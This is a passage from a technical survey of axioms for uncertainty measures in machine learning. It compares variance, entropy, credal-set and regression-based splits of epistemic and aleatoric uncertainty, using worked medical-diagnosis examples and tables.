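Wimmer and colleagues also object to the direction in which MI changes. They argue that even someone who thinks uncertainty should depend on location would expect more of it for [0.3, 0.7], which has more probability close to 0.5. TU and AU are higher there, but MI is lower. Sale and colleagues repeat this argument in the variance preprint. But being close to 0.5 is a reason to expect high AU, not high EU. In the same passage, Sale and colleagues defend A5 by arguing that EU should measure only how much the learner knows, without mixing in the AU that this knowledge implies. By that standard, there is no reason to expect EU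 to fall towards the edge either.

MI rises towards the edge because log loss penalises an error of the same size more heavily there. A doctor who announces 0.5 when θ is 0.6 expects to lose 0.029 bits more than a doctor who knows θ. If the doctor announces 0.1 when θ is 0.2, the extra expected loss is 0.064 bits. The doctor with the belief near the edge therefore has more to gain from learning θ.

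For variance, the proof of A5 takes one line. If every candidate moves by a constant z, the mean moves by z too, and the two cancel:

Var(θ_k + z_k) = E[(θ_k + z_k − θ̄_k − z_k)²] = Var(θ_k).

This is true of each label, so it is also true of the sum over labels, even if a hospital gives each label its own fixed weight.

### Why A5 selects squared loss

Variance is in fact the only loss-based measure that satisfies A5 for two outcomes, apart from changes of scale. Every loss-based measure of EU is a Jensen gap, E[G(θ)] − G(θ̄), and one can find out which functions G are compatible with A5 by testing the gap on two nearby points. Assume that G is twice differentiable, and let Q have half its probability on x − d and half on x + d. Then

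EU(Q) = ½G(x − d) + ½G(x + d) − G(x) ≈ ½G″(x)d².

The gap is half the curvature of G at x times the squared distance of each candidate from the mean. Changing x while keeping d fixed is a location shift, so A5 requires the gap to be the same at every x. Dividing by d² and letting d shrink to zero shows that G″ must be the same everywhere. G is then a quadratic function, (c/2)θ² plus a linear part. The linear part cancels in the gap, which leaves

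EU(Q) = (c/2) Var(θ).

Log loss is far from meeting this condition. In bits, the curvature of its G is 1/(θ(1 − θ) ln 2), which is 5.8 at θ = 0.5 and 73.6 at θ = 0.02. MI is 0.0003 bits when two networks give the patient probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, but 0.0038 bits, 13 times as high, when they give 0.01 and 0.03. The G of zero-one loss bends only at 0.5, where it isn't differentiable. Zero-one loss also fails A5, as shown earlier when its epistemic uncertainty fell to zero for the uniform distribution on [0, 0.4].

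With more than two outcomes, the same test applies in every direction on the simplex, and G must again be quadratic. It can still weight the outcomes differently, as the weighted variance does. If the measure has to treat all labels alike, it must be the sum of the variances, up to scale.

The result can also be interpreted in terms of mistakes. The extra loss from announcing one distribution when another is true is a Bregman divergence, which for log loss is the KL divergence. Alamri and colleagues point out that only quadratic functions give symmetric Bregman divergences. So a loss-based measure satisfies A5 only if announcing 0.2 when the true probability is 0.1 adds as much loss as announcing 0.1 when it is 0.2.

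Outside the loss-based family, A5 is easier to satisfy. The standard deviation satisfies both A5 and the strict version of A3. The Wasserstein measure satisfies A5 because the best point q moves with the belief, and differential entropy does because a shift does not change how concentrated the density is. A5 singles out variance only if EU must also be the expected reduction in loss from learning θ.

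### Moving towards the centre (A4)

A4 requires AU and TU to rise (the strict version), or at least not fall (the weak version), when a belief moves towards the centre without changing shape. Entropy satisfies the strict version for TU, because the entropy of the average prediction rises all the way to the centre, but it does not satisfy even the weak version for AU. In the label-wise paper, Sale and colleagues claim A4 for their entropy-based measures "only for TU", but they don't give an example in which AU falls.

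Here is one. Five of six networks give the patient a probability of 0.35 and the sixth gives 0.95, so the average is 0.45. Now add 0.05 to every prediction. Five networks give 0.40, the sixth gives 1.00, and the average is 0.50. The patient's outcome has become harder to predict, yet AU falls from 0.826 to 0.809 bits. The entropy of the five predictions goes up a little, from 0.934 to 0.971 bits each, but the entropy of the sixth drops from 0.286 bits to zero. (The repaired definition of a center-shift requires the mean to stop short of the centre. Adding 0.04 instead of 0.05 meets that condition, and AU still falls, to 0.817 bits.)

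Under squared loss, with each measure summed over the two labels, the shift in this example raises TU from 0.495 to 0.500 and, by A5, leaves EU at 0.1. AU is TU minus EU, so it must rise too, from 0.395 to 0.400. Sale and colleagues use this argument to prove the strict A4 for variance.

It is debatable whether the fall in entropy is a fault. One of the six candidates has moved to complete certainty, and a doctor who learned θ would on average face less randomness than before, as measured by log loss. A4 is most convincing when all the candidates lie on the same side of 0.5, so that the shift brings each of them closer to 0.5, or at least carries none far past it. In the example, the shift brings five candidates closer to 0.5 and moves the sixth further away.

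For two outcomes, A4 turns out to be as restrictive as A5. Let H(θ) be the lowest expected loss for a known θ, so that AU is E[H(θ)], and assume that H has a continuous slope, H′. A small shift s changes AU by about s·E[H′(θ)]. Even the weak A4 requires this average slope to be at least zero when the mean of Q is below 0.5 and at most zero when the mean is above 0.5. When the mean is exactly 0.5, the average slope must therefore be zero. Now place one candidate at 0.5 − a and another at 0.5 + b, with weights b/(a + b) and a/(a + b), which make the mean 0.5. Setting the average slope to zero gives

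H′(0.5 − a)/a = −H′(0.5 + b)/b.

The left side depends only on a and the right side only on b, so both equal some constant c. The slope of H is then c(0.5 − θ), so H(θ) is a multiple of θ(1 − θ) plus a constant, which again corresponds to squared loss.

The table gives the verdicts for all the measures, with equal weights on the labels.

| Measures | A4 for TU | A4 for AU | A5 for EU |
|---|---|---|---|
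| Entropy, with MI as EU | strict | fails | fails |
| Label-wise entropy | strict | fails | fails |
| Variance | strict | strict | satisfies |
| Zero-one loss | strict | fails | fails |
| Wasserstein distance | strict | fails | satisfies |
| Expected pairwise KL | fails | fails | fails |
| Differential entropy | not defined | not defined | satisfies |

The zero-one and Wasserstein measures share a formula for AU, which fails A4. For example, if three networks give 0, 0.6 and 0.6, adding 0.05 to each moves the mean from 0.4 to 0.45, but AU falls from 0.267 to 0.25. The pairwise measure's TU can also fall, because it is very high whenever a candidate probability is close to 0 or 1. If two networks give 0.001 and 0.5, adding 0.1 to both lowers this TU from 1.75 to 1.19 bits.

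If the labels have unequal weights, variance fails A4 too, but Sale and colleagues show in the variance preprint that a modified axiom holds. AU and TU rise when a belief moves towards the point β where the weighted uncertainty Σ w_k θ_k(1 − θ_k) is greatest. They give a formula for this point:

β_k = ½(1 − ((K − 2)/w_k) / Σ_j (1/w_j)).

They state the formula for β for any positive weights, but with four or more labels it can give a negative probability. With weights of 1, 10, 10 and 10, for example, β₁ is −0.27. The weighted uncertainty is then greatest on the boundary of the simplex, at (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The modified axiom still holds if β is defined as that point, because the proof needs only a concave function and its maximum.

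### Rare outcomes have little variance

Variance pays for A5 when an outcome is rare. Since θ_k lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than θ_k itself, and so

Var(θ_k) = E[θ_k²] − θ̄_k² ≤ θ̄_k(1 − θ̄_k).

For a diagnosis with an average probability of 0.5, the variance can reach 0.25. For one with an average probability of 0.01, it cannot exceed 0.0099, and it reaches that limit only if one network in a hundred gives the diagnosis a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0. Toure and Stephens call this boundary suppression. It can hide disagreements that matter to a doctor. Suppose one network gives a rare cancer a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.01. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but the variance is only about 0.000025, the same as for estimates of 0.50 and 0.51 for a common cold.

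If a hospital ranks diagnoses by variance, the rare ones will therefore tend to come last. Toure and Stephens consider this wrong when the rare classes are the dangerous ones, so they deliberately give up A5.

Their measure comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there. Expand the entropy of a candidate θ around the average θ̄, in natural-logarithm units. The second derivative of −Σ θ_k ln θ_k with respect to θ_k is −1/θ_k, and there are no terms that mix two labels. When one averages over Q, the slope terms vanish because the deviations from the mean average to zero. What remains is

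E[H(θ)] ≈ H(θ̄) − ½ Σ Var(θ_k)/θ̄_k.

MI is H(θ̄) − E[H(θ)], so it is approximately the sum of one term per class:

I(Y;Θ) ≈ Σ C_k, with C_k = Var(θ_k)/(2θ̄_k).

For two outcomes, the sum is the variance times half the curvature of log loss at the mean, as in the test on two nearby points. Toure and Stephens show that the sum fails A5, using two equally likely candidates, 0.2 and 0.4. The sum falls from 0.0238 to 0.0202 when the candidates shift to 0.35 and 0.55. Exact MI falls from 0.0242 to 0.0203, so the approximation is good for beliefs this narrow.

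Dividing the bound on the variance by 2θ̄_k gives C_k ≤ ½(1 − θ̄_k), which approaches ½ instead of zero for a rare class. Toure and Stephens say that failing A5 is exactly what prevents the suppression, since a measure that ignores the mean could not correct for it. In their experiments on photographs of diabetic eye disease, C_k for the serious grades was better than variance at identifying which cases to refer to a human.

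### What the correction costs

However, a measure can fail A5 and still show boundary suppression, as MI does. Toure and Stephens note that MI splits exactly into one term per class, E[θ_k ln(θ_k/θ̄_k)], and that each term goes to zero as its class becomes rare. The same happens to any Jensen gap whose G is continuous. When a doctor is 99% sure that a disease strikes nobody with a given record and 1% sure that it strikes everybody with that record, learning θ will probably confirm what the doctor already expects, so the average reduction in loss is small.

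The sum of the C_k, by contrast, does not shrink for such beliefs. For any vertex mixture that gives every outcome some weight, each C_k is at its limit, and the limits add up to (K − 1)/2. Toure and Stephens derive this maximum and show that the vertex mixture with equal weights attains it, but mixtures with unequal weights attain it too. With two outcomes, the sum is 0.5 for an ensemble in which one network in a hundred is certain of illness and the rest are certain of health, and it is also 0.5 for an ensemble that is split evenly. Exact MI is 0.056 for the first ensemble and 0.693 for the second. Someone who wants a single dissenting network to set off an alarm may welcome this, but the sum then no longer approximates MI. With ten outcomes its maximum is 4.5, almost twice the highest possible MI of 2.3.

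The approximation fails because the curvature, 1/θ_k, changes quickly near zero. Suppose nine networks give the patient a probability of 0.01 and the tenth network gives 0.11. The average is 0.02 and the variance is 0.0009, so the sum of the C_k is 0.0230, while the exact MI is 0.0130. The expansion uses the curvature at 0.02 all the way up to 0.11, where the true curvature is much lower.

The next term of the expansion involves the third central moment, m₃ = E[(θ_k − θ̄_k)³], which is positive if a few networks lie far above the rest. Toure and Stephens use the size of that term relative to C_k as a warning sign:

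ρ_k = |m₃| / (3θ̄_k Var(θ_k)).

Toure and Stephens treat C_k as unreliable when ρ_k exceeds 0.3, which they call a practical tolerance. For illness in the ensemble of ten, ρ_k is 1.33, so the check correctly flags the estimate. Subtracting the term would not repair the estimate, because C_k would fall from 0.0225 to −0.0075, violating A0. Toure and Stephens give this risk of negative values as a reason for using the term only as a diagnostic. They add that further terms improve the approximation only if the candidates lie close to the mean, but a measure of uncertainty is needed most when they do not.

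Errors can also occur without the warning. If half of the networks give 0 and half give 1, the deviations are symmetric, so m₃ and ρ_k are both zero. But the sum of the C_k is 0.5 and exact MI is 0.693, an error of 28%. A low ρ_k rules out errors from lopsided disagreement, but wide disagreement can still cause them.

A hospital that worries about missing a rare cancer can also keep variance and give that cancer a larger fixed weight. The weighted variance still satisfies A5, and the weight reflects how bad a mistake would be. C_k in effect uses the weight 1/(2θ̄_k), which is large for any diagnosis to which the networks assign a low average probability, whether it is a dangerous cancer or a harmless rash.

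### Equal widths and equal evidence

Suppose one doctor knows that θ is either 0.50 or 0.51, another knows that it is either 0.00 or 0.01, and each thinks their two values are equally likely. A5 requires their EU to be the same. The variance is 0.000025 for both, but MI is 0.00007 bits for the first doctor and 0.005 bits for the second, about 70 times as high.

A5 is sensible if the number of patients is what matters. A hospital that plans beds for 100,000 people with this record will be uncertain about 1,000 beds in either case. But if the question is whether the disease can occur at all, the second doctor cannot yet say whether a test for it would ever be useful, while the first will order the same tests whichever value is right. Alamri and colleagues favor log loss here. They attribute part of MI's success to its high curvature near zero, which makes the underlying loss sensitive to probability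 placed on very rare events.

The two doubts also take very different amounts of data to settle. If θ is 0.01, the chance of seeing no case among 300 patients is about 5%, so a few hundred patients will usually settle the second doctor's question. Telling 0.50 from 0.51 with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 27,000 patients.

The argument for A5 takes equal widths to mean equal knowledge, but one could also call two doctors equally well informed if they have seen the same number of cases. Suppose both start from the uniform belief and each sees ten patients. The first doctor finds five ill, and the second finds none. The variance of θ is then 0.0192 for the first doctor and 0.0059 for the second, less than a third as much. MI is nearly equal, at 0.058 and 0.051 bits.

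The reason is that after n patients the variance of such a belief is θ̄(1 − θ̄)/(n + 3). For two outcomes, the Taylor approximation of MI divides this variance by 2θ̄(1 − θ̄), giving 1/(2(n + 3)), which depends only on the number of patients. So MI is roughly equal for doctors who have seen the same amount of data, whereas variance is equal for doctors whose beliefs are equally wide. The doctor who saw no cases does know θ more precisely in absolute terms, and the variance correctly reflects that. But this precision comes from where θ seems to lie, not from additional evidence, so A5 is hard to defend as a requirement for every measure of EU.

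## Axioms for credal sets

For the patient, a credal set is an interval [a, b] of possible values of θ. These values have no weights, so they have no average prediction. A3 does not apply because it concerns spreads that preserve that average. The literature on credal sets, which is older than the axioms of Wimmer and colleagues, instead compares beliefs by whether one set contains the other.

### Inclusion instead of spread

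If every θ in Q also belongs to Q′, a doctor with Q has ruled out at least as much as a doctor with Q′. Monotonicity then requires U(Q) ≤ U(Q′), where U is a measure of uncertainty. This ranks some pairs that A3 does not. For example, [0, 0.4] lies inside [0, 1], but the uniform distributions on these intervals have different means, so neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other. However, A3 applies to some changes that inclusion does not detect. When only the middle predictions of an ensemble spread out, the smallest interval containing all its predictions stays the same.

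Credal sets need no separate axiom for complete ignorance. The whole simplex contains every credal set, so under monotonicity no set can have more uncertainty than the simplex. For second-order distributions, A2 and the strict A3 conflict because the vertex mixture is a spread of the uniform belief. For credal sets, the vertex mixture corresponds to {0, 1}, a subset of [0, 1], so under monotonicity the doctor who knows that the disease strikes everybody or nobody never has more uncertainty than the doctor who knows nothing.

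The second doctor can have strictly more epistemic uncertainty only if credal sets are allowed to be non-convex. Requiring convexity replaces {0, 1} with its convex hull [0, 1], so both doctors have the same set and every measure gives them the same value.

The requirement that EU ignore location is also easier to defend for credal sets than for second-order distributions. One way to learn a credal set is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which updates a family of priors on the same data. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022) applies it to coin tossing. With the paper's settings, if k of n patients are ill, the interval for the probability of illness runs from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). After ten patients, it is [0.42, 0.58] if five are ill and [0, 0.17] if none are. Both intervals have a width of 1/6 because the width depends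 only on the number of patients, so in this model equal widths mean equal evidence.

Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that uncertainty falls as data come in. If the first patient is ill and the second healthy, the interval narrows from [1/3, 1] to [1/4, 3/4], but neither interval contains the other.

### The classical axioms and a shorter list

In 2005 Joaquín Abellán and George Klir published requirements for uncertainty measures on credal sets. Hüllermeier and colleagues list six that later authors took from this work:

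- Range: U is non-negative and has an upper bound, which it reaches for the whole simplex.
- Continuity: a small change to the set causes only a small change in U.
- Monotonicity: a larger set never has less uncertainty.
- Probability consistency: if the set has only one member, U is the Shannon entropy of that distribution.
- Subadditivity: U for two questions together is at most the sum of U for each question.
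- Additivity: the two sides are equal if the questions are independent.

Bronevich and Klir (2008), in *Axioms for uncertainty measures on belief functions and credal sets*, proposed a system of this kind for TU. It yields Shannon entropy for a single distribution and Hartley's measure, log₂ |A|, for a learner who knows only that the outcome is in the set A. They found that upper entropy, the largest entropy of any distribution in the credal set, meets all their requirements. Harmanec had singled out the same measure for his own list.

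Probability consistency makes sense only for TU, since EU should be zero when the set has one member. Bronevich and Rozenberg (2021), in *Generalized Hartley Measures on Credal Sets*, restate a fuller system with separate conditions for EU and AU. EU must be zero for a single distribution, AU must be zero if the set contains every distribution on some group of outcomes, and the two must add up to TU. The condition on AU implies that a doctor who knows nothing about the new disease has no AU. Hüllermeier and colleagues reject this result, as do Wimmer and colleagues.

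González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, use a shorter list. They keep boundedness, continuity and monotonicity, but relax probability consistency so that U can be any function of the single distribution. They also require that U can be computed by optimising over the extreme points (corners) of the set. For a set built from ten networks' predictions, that means checking at most ten points.

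They leave out subadditivity and additivity because these properties are about combining several questions, while a classifier's prediction concerns only one. A second reason is that both properties depend on a definition of independence for sets, and there are several such definitions.

The shorter list rules out few measures. Every measure meets the relaxed consistency condition, because its value for a single distribution always depends only on that distribution. Even a measure that assigns 1 to every credal set satisfies all five conditions. A list for EU should at least add the counterpart of the stricter A1, which requires EU to be zero if and only if the set has one member.

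### Why subadditivity fails for epistemic uncertainty

That extra condition conflicts with subadditivity, which is a stronger reason to drop the joint conditions than the one González-García and colleagues give. The conflict follows from an example by Bronevich and Rozenberg. Suppose the doctor knows that half of the people with a certain record are ill and that half carry a certain gene variant, but not how illness and the variant are related. The credal set then consists of the joint distribution in which exactly the carriers are ill, the one in which exactly the non-carriers are ill, and all mixtures of the two.

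For each question on its own, the doctor knows the probability exactly, so EU is zero. Subadditivity then requires EU to be zero for the pair of questions too. But the doctor does not know whether the variant is associated with the disease, and the probability that a patient has both or neither could be anything from 0 to 1. Any measure that is zero only for single distributions must give this set of joint distributions a positive value and so violate subadditivity.

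Bronevich and Rozenberg similarly conclude that no extension of Hartley's measure to all credal sets can be subadditive and also never rise when answers are merged. Merging answers discards detail, so it should not create uncertainty. But a subadditive measure would give 0 to the pair of questions, and EU would then have to rise if the four possible answers were merged into "both or neither" and "exactly one", because the doctor is completely ignorant about the merged question.

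### The Hartley measure and the entropy bounds

The best-known extension is the generalised Hartley measure, which Abellán and Moral (1999), in *A Non-specificity Measure for Convex Sets of Probability Distributions*, introduced for credal sets:

GH(Q) = Σ m(A) log₂ |A|.

The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any member of Q gives it, and m(A) is the part of this lower probability that the smaller events inside A do not already account for. For the patient, the lower probability is a for "ill" and 1 − b for "healthy", which leaves b − a for the pair {ill, healthy}. Since log₂ 1 = 0 and log₂ 2 = 1, the measure is b − a.

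Abellán and Moral prove that the measure is monotone. For any number of outcomes, its value also stays the same when the set is shifted by a constant, because the shift changes m only for single outcomes, which have a weight of log₂ 1 = 0.

They also wrongly claim that the measure is subadditive. In the example with the gene variant, Bronevich and Rozenberg calculate 0.83 bits for the pair of questions and 0 for each question alone. The original proof assumes that every joint distribution in the set is a mixture of distributions under which the two questions are independent. The example violates this assumption because the only such distribution gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.25, and the extremes of the set are not mixtures of it.

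Upper entropy, S\*, measures TU. In 2006 Abellán, Klir and Moral proposed two ways to split it, which Shaker and Hüllermeier later applied to ensembles:

S\* = (S\* − GH) + GH and S\* = S₋ + (S\* − S₋).

Here S₋ is the lower entropy, the smallest entropy of any member of the set. In each split, the first term measures AU and the second EU.

For an interval, S\* is 1 bit if the interval contains 0.5, and otherwise the entropy at the endpoint nearer to 0.5. S₋ is the entropy at the endpoint farther from 0.5. The difference S\* − S₋ is 1 − h(0.3) = 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits for [0.3, 0.7], 1 − h(0.85) = 0.390 bits for [0.45, 0.85], and h(0.4) − h(0) = 0.971 bits for [0, 0.4].

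| Measure | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.45, 0.85] | [0, 0.4] | [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: generalised Hartley (bits) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| EU: upper minus lower entropy (bits) | 0.119 | 0.390 | 0.971 | 1 |
| AU: lower entropy (bits) | 0.881 | 0.610 | 0 | 0 |
| AU: upper entropy minus Hartley (bits) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.571 | 0 |
| TU: upper entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.971 | 1 |

The two measures of EU have the same values for complete ignorance and for single distributions, and both are monotone, but location affects them very differently. The entropy difference is 0.971 for a doctor who knows that θ is at most 0.4, almost as high as for one who knows nothing. Hüllermeier and colleagues explain that the two measures quantify different things. The Hartley measure describes how uncertain the doctor is about θ, whereas the entropy difference describes how uncertain the doctor is about the amount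 of chance. A value of 0.971 is sensible for uncertainty about the amount of chance, because the interval [0, 0.4] leaves almost every amount possible, but it is a poor measure of how little the doctor knows about θ.

### The critique of splitting by subtraction

Hüllermeier and colleagues object to both splits because each computes one part by subtraction. Upper entropy and the Hartley measure are well justified separately, but the first is about outcomes and the second about θ, so there is no reason to expect their difference to mean anything. The values in the table support this objection. For [0.3, 0.7], S\* − GH gives an AU of 0.6 bits, although every θ in the interval has an entropy of at least 0.881, so the difference can fall outside the possible range. For [0, 0.4], it gives 0.571 bits, although θ could be 0, which has zero entropy, so the difference is not a lower bound on the true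 AU either.

Defining TU as the sum of two well-justified measures does not work either. S₋ + GH is 1 bit for {0.5} but 0.87 bits for [0.1, 0.5], so a set can have less TU than one of its subsets.

Lower entropy is not monotone, because a larger set can include a θ with less entropy. Hüllermeier and colleagues do not consider this a fault, because lower entropy is the amount of chance that the doctor can be sure of, which should grow as the doctor rules out more values of θ. They suggest reporting AU as the range from S₋ to S\*, without requiring it to be part of a sum.

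They also criticise upper entropy, which reaches its maximum whenever the set contains the even split. It gives 1 bit to both {0.5} and [0, 1], so the credal version of TU, like the entropy of the average prediction, cannot distinguish a known even chance from complete ignorance.

For two outcomes, they propose a different measure of TU, min(1 − a, b), which splits into

min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a).

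The left side is a worst-case error rate. A doctor who answers "ill" could be wrong with probability up to 1 − a, and one who answers "healthy" with probability up to b, so the doctor picks the answer with the smaller maximum. This rate is 0.5 for the well-studied disease and 1 for the new disease. On the right, min(a, 1 − b) is the error rate that remains even in the best case, and b − a is the Hartley measure. The three intervals have TU values of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4.

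Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that six properties determine this measure uniquely. Write an interval with midpoint μ ≤ 0.5 and half-width δ. They require that widening an interval always have the same effect wherever it lies, and that shifting a single point towards 0.5 always have the same effect too. With no uncertainty at θ = 0, this gives

U = cμ + c′δ.

Setting U to 1 for complete ignorance, where μ = δ = 0.5, gives c + c′ = 2. The last property gives shifting and widening equal weight, so c = c′ = 1 and U = μ + δ = b. Symmetry between the two outcomes then determines U for midpoints above 0.5.

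Only the sixth property rules out c = 2 and c′ = 0, values for which the width of the interval has no effect and a known even split gets the maximum TU. Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge that for prediction, a known even split is arguably already the worst case, and someone who takes that view has no reason to accept the sixth property.

They tested the measures on nine standard datasets with random forests of 100 trees, letting the classifier refuse the cases with the highest uncertainty. Most measures worked well, but S\* − GH and S\* − S₋, the two obtained by subtraction, did clearly worse. S\* − S₋ may have done worse because a classifier that uses it refuses the patient with the interval [0, 0.4] before the patient with [0.3, 0.7], even though every θ in [0, 0.4] makes "healthy" the more likely answer.

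### Why volume fails with three classes

For two outcomes, b − a is also the length of the credal set, which suggests using area for three outcomes and volume for more. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) find in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* that length is a good measure for two outcomes but that volume is not for three or more.

Suppose a doctor considers three diagnoses. Either the first is certain, or the second and third each have a probability of one half. The credal set is the line segment from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5). A line segment has no area, so EU would be zero, although the probability of the first diagnosis could be anything from 0 to 1.

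Abellán and Moral already rejected volume in 1999 because of this segment. They added a third corner at (0, 0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε), which turns the segment into a thin triangle. The triangle covers a share ε of the simplex, so its area shrinks to zero with ε, while the doctor's ignorance about the first diagnosis stays the same.

Area is continuous and monotone, but it fails because zero no longer means that the doctor knows θ. Measuring each set in its own dimension, with length for segments and area for triangles, would violate continuity, because the value would jump from almost zero to a positive length when the thin triangle became a segment. It would also violate monotonicity. With the usual coordinates, the whole simplex has an area of 0.87 and each of its edges a length of 1.41, so a completely ignorant doctor would be assigned less EU than one who had ruled out one diagnosis. Sale and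 colleagues also try replacing a flat set with a full-dimensional one of matching volume, but this violates continuity as well.

Another problem with volume is that it becomes very sensitive to the exact boundary of the credal set when there are many classes. Shrinking the set by 1% in every direction reduces its volume by 2% for three classes but by more than 99.99% for 1,000. Sale and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, that most of the volume lies near the boundary when there are many classes. A learner's exact choice of boundary is often arbitrary, so the measured EU would be arbitrary too.

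### Distances within the set

The length of an interval is also the distance between its two ends, and this idea generalises better. In 2025 Siu Lun Chau, Michele Caprio and Krikamol Muandet proposed maximum mean imprecision (MMI). In the version for classification that Wang and colleagues use, it is the widest range of probabilities that the credal set allows for any event:

MMI(Q) = max over A of [P̄(A) − P̲(A)],

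where P̄ and P̲ are the upper and lower probabilities. For the patient, this is b − a again. For the segment with three diagnoses it is 1, because the probability of the first diagnosis ranges from 0 to 1.

González-García and colleagues start from the total variation distance, d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_y − q_y|, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. They define

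- EU as half the largest distance between two members of the set;
- AU for a single member as its distance to the nearest vertex, and AU for the set as the range of these values;
- TU as the largest distance from a member of the set to a vertex, for the vertex that makes this distance smallest.

The factor of one half keeps EU from exceeding TU, because the distance between two members is at most the sum of their distances to any vertex. Shifting the whole set leaves the distances between members unchanged, so EU does not depend on location. For the patient, EU is (b − a)/2, which is 0.2 for all three intervals, and TU is the worst-case error rate of Hüllermeier and colleagues.

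With two outcomes, TU is the lowest possible AU plus twice EU. With more outcomes, this need not hold, and González-García and colleagues do not require it. Suppose the first of three diagnoses has a probability of exactly 0.5, and the doctor doesn't know how the other half divides between the second and third. TU is 0.5, because a doctor who names the first diagnosis is wrong half the time whatever θ is. The lowest possible AU is also 0.5. EU is still 0.25 because the doctor doesn't know θ, even though learning it would not help the doctor name the most likely diagnosis.

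Under total variation, this measure of EU is half of MMI, because the largest distance between two members is also the widest range for any event. González-García and colleagues object to MMI because different credal sets can have the same upper and lower probabilities. By their own identity, the objection applies equally to the total variation version of their measure. For example, the segment from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5) has the same upper and lower probabilities as the set of all distributions in which neither the second nor the third diagnosis exceeds 0.5. A doctor who holds the segment knows that the second and third diagnoses are equally likely, but a doctor who holds the larger set, which covers half of the simplex, does not.

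The Hartley measure also gives these two sets the same value. Abellán and Moral defend the tie by arguing that the extra distributions add randomness, not imprecision. This argument is hard to accept if the doctor must decide whether to test for the second or the third diagnosis first.

The table gives the verdicts for three or more classes. All five measures are continuous. The last column shows the EU of the segment as a share of the highest EU any set can have.

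| Measure of EU | Monotone | Zero only for a single distribution | Ignores location | EU of the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Hartley | yes | yes | yes | 63% |
| Upper minus lower entropy | yes | yes | no | 100% |
| Volume | yes | no | yes | 0% |
| Maximum mean imprecision | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| Half the largest distance | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

The Hartley measure has the best record, since it also distinguishes the segment from complete ignorance. But computing it takes on the order of 3^K steps for K classes, which is 59,049 for ten classes and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Computing the largest distance only requires comparing each pair of networks. On 59 datasets with at most ten classes, González-García and colleagues let classifiers refuse uncertain cases and averaged the accuracy over all refusal rates. The average was 87.1% with the Hartley measure, 86.8%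 with their measure and 79.5% with the entropy difference. The Hartley measure took about nine seconds per dataset, and their measure took 0.004 seconds.

Measures based on the extremes of a set are sensitive to outliers. When the predictions of the ten networks that illustrated A3 spread out, their interval grows from [0.4, 0.6] to [0, 1], which represents complete ignorance, but their variance reaches only a fifth of the maximum. González-García and colleagues acknowledge that a single badly calibrated network can distort their measures, and they attribute this mainly to how the set was built. Some methods build the set only from the predictions that lie closest together, which removes bad outliers but also correct ones.

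## Axioms for numerical predictions

In regression, the doctor predicts a number, such as the diameter of the patient's tumour after treatment. The diameter can take infinitely many values, so the first-order distribution is now a density, and the set of all densities has infinitely many dimensions. In practice, the doctor picks a family of densities with a few parameters. For a Gaussian, θ is the pair (μ, σ²), the mean and variance of the diameter, and Q is a belief about that pair. An ensemble whose networks each output a mean and a variance gives such a Q.

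### What does not carry over

The original A2 requires EU to be maximal at the uniform distribution, but no probability distribution is uniform over all real numbers. Every interval of length 1 would need the same probability, so the total would be infinite if that probability were positive and zero otherwise, when it must be 1.

The original A4 requires AU to rise as a belief moves towards the even split, which Sale and colleagues call the canonical point of maximal AU. Regression has no such point, because a Gaussian's variance has no upper limit.

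Entropy also behaves differently for a density, where it becomes differential entropy. For a Gaussian this is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), which is negative whenever σ is below 0.242 in whatever unit the doctor uses. Switching to a unit c times smaller multiplies every diameter by c and adds log₂ c to the entropy. Going from centimetres to millimetres therefore adds 3.32 bits, although the tumour has not changed.

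Two distributions can also give almost the same probability to every event and still differ in differential entropy by any amount, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose 1% of tumours shrink to almost nothing. As the range of their diameters narrows towards zero, the entropy falls without limit, even though the other 99% of the distribution stays the same.

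### A Gaussian with an uncertain mean or variance

Suppose one doctor knows that σ is 0.2 cm and believes that μ follows a Gaussian with mean 3 cm and standard deviation 0.2 cm. A second doctor knows that μ is 3 cm but thinks σ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 cm.

By the law of total variance, Var(Y) = E[σ²] + Var(μ), where the first term on the right is AU and the second is EU. For the first doctor, both are 0.04 cm². For the second, AU is 0.05 cm², the average of 0.01 and 0.09, and EU is zero because μ is known.

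The entropy split needs the average prediction. For the first doctor this is a Gaussian with variance 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so

I(Y;Θ) = ½ log₂(0.08/0.04) = 0.5 bits.

For the second doctor it is an equal mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, whose entropy one has to compute numerically.

| | Uncertain mean, in cm | Uncertain mean, in mm | Uncertain variance, in cm | Uncertain variance, in mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
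| AU, variance | 0.04 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 |
| EU, variance | 0.04 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| TU, variance | 0.08 | 8 | 0.05 | 5 |
| AU, entropy (bits) | −0.27 | 3.05 | −0.48 | 2.84 |
| EU, entropy (bits) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| TU, entropy (bits) | 0.23 | 3.55 | −0.21 | 3.11 |

Changing the unit from centimetres to millimetres multiplies all the variances by 100, so the share of TU that is epistemic does not change. For the first doctor it is half in either unit. With entropy, the change adds 3.32 bits to both AU and TU, so their difference, MI, stays the same, but MI's share of TU changes. For the first doctor, MI is 14% of TU in millimetres and more than twice TU in centimetres.

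### The adapted axioms

Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025), in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, rewrote the list for outcomes of this kind:

- A0: TU, AU and EU are non-negative.
- A1: EU is zero if and only if Q is a Dirac measure.
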